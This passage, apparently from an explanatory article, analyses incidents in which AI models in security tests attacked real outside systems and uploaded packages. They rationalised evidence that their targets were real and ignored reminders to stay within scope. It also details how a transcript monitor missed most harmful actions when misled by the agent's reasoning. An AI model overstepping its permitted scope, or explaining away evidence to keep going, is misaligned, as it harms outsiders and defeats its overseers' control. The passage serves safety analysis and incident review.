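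Part of this gap is reasonable. The copies didn't have the false statement about internet access, so they had less reason to expect a simulation, and the researchers asked them a question that the original model rarely asked itself. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, and the evidence from those actions should have outweighed one false statement. Instead, it became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. When the researchers paused the run at different points and asked about this, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers shortly after it chose its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package.

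The researchers also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. When they gave Mythos 5 stronger signs that the situation was real, just before it committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead with the upload in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. A line stating outright that the connection led to the public internet stopped it from uploading by that route in every replay, though in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

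Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task came immediately before its next action. It stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's tendency to continue what it was doing overrode the instruction.

The internal research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism, was also unreliable. When the researchers replayed the moment of the decision, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Nobody has published a similar test of Gemini's decisions to stop, so it is hard to know how reliable they were.

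Newer models did better in simulated versions of these events. In an exercise that could be solved only by exceeding the permitted limits, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake, so the test doesn't measure how these models behave when that belief is wrong. The automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

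### What kind of failure it was

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". People had given the models a false premise, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realism was weak evidence that it was real. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He had called OpenAI's escape mainly a story about containment, and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure.

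This reading has good support. The incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been properly isolated. The reading also fits the behaviour of the two models that lost their targets. Opus 4.6 asked to stop eight times. The internal research model quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target when researchers gave it a way to end an impossible task without penalty. The premise can't explain everything, though, because Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in AISI's tests, where internet access was intentional. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

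By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its July account, saying that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed two faults in the models, one of which it called "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The comparison with separate copies supports this explanation. So do the internal research model's answers, because whenever researchers asked whether it had been biased, it at least partly agreed. Anthropic also found hints in Mythos 5's internal activity that the model registered the systems as real while writing that they were simulated, but it treats this evidence as weak.

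The other fault was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example because it correctly judged that the company was real. Adding a business record that confirmed this barely changed how often the model acted against the company, from 69% of replays to about 67%. A banner on the company's system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore respected a clear prohibition but hardly ever checked whether it had permission. Mythos 5 was reckless in a different way, often continuing after it had acknowledged that real harm was possible, like the command-line agents that noticed a problem without revising their plan.

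No single reading fits all four incidents. The false premise and the broken abort command explain much of what Opus 4.6 did, but very little of what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised a real company. All three readings seem to apply to Mythos 5: people set up the mistake, the model explained away the evidence against it, and its doubts rarely changed what it did.

Training may have contributed to the mistake, though Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. As in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, the model had little reason to learn what to do when the usual pattern fails.

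### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused its security tests and added a monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also asks outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a configuration mistake can make the old statement false, but the new instruction would still apply.

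AISI is adding monitoring that can intervene during a test, as well as finer control over internet access. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and staff.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which uses a language model to review transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The internal research model's written reasoning instead helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not described the harm it caused.

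Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models. Mythos 5's final training omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because Anthropic worried that they made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.
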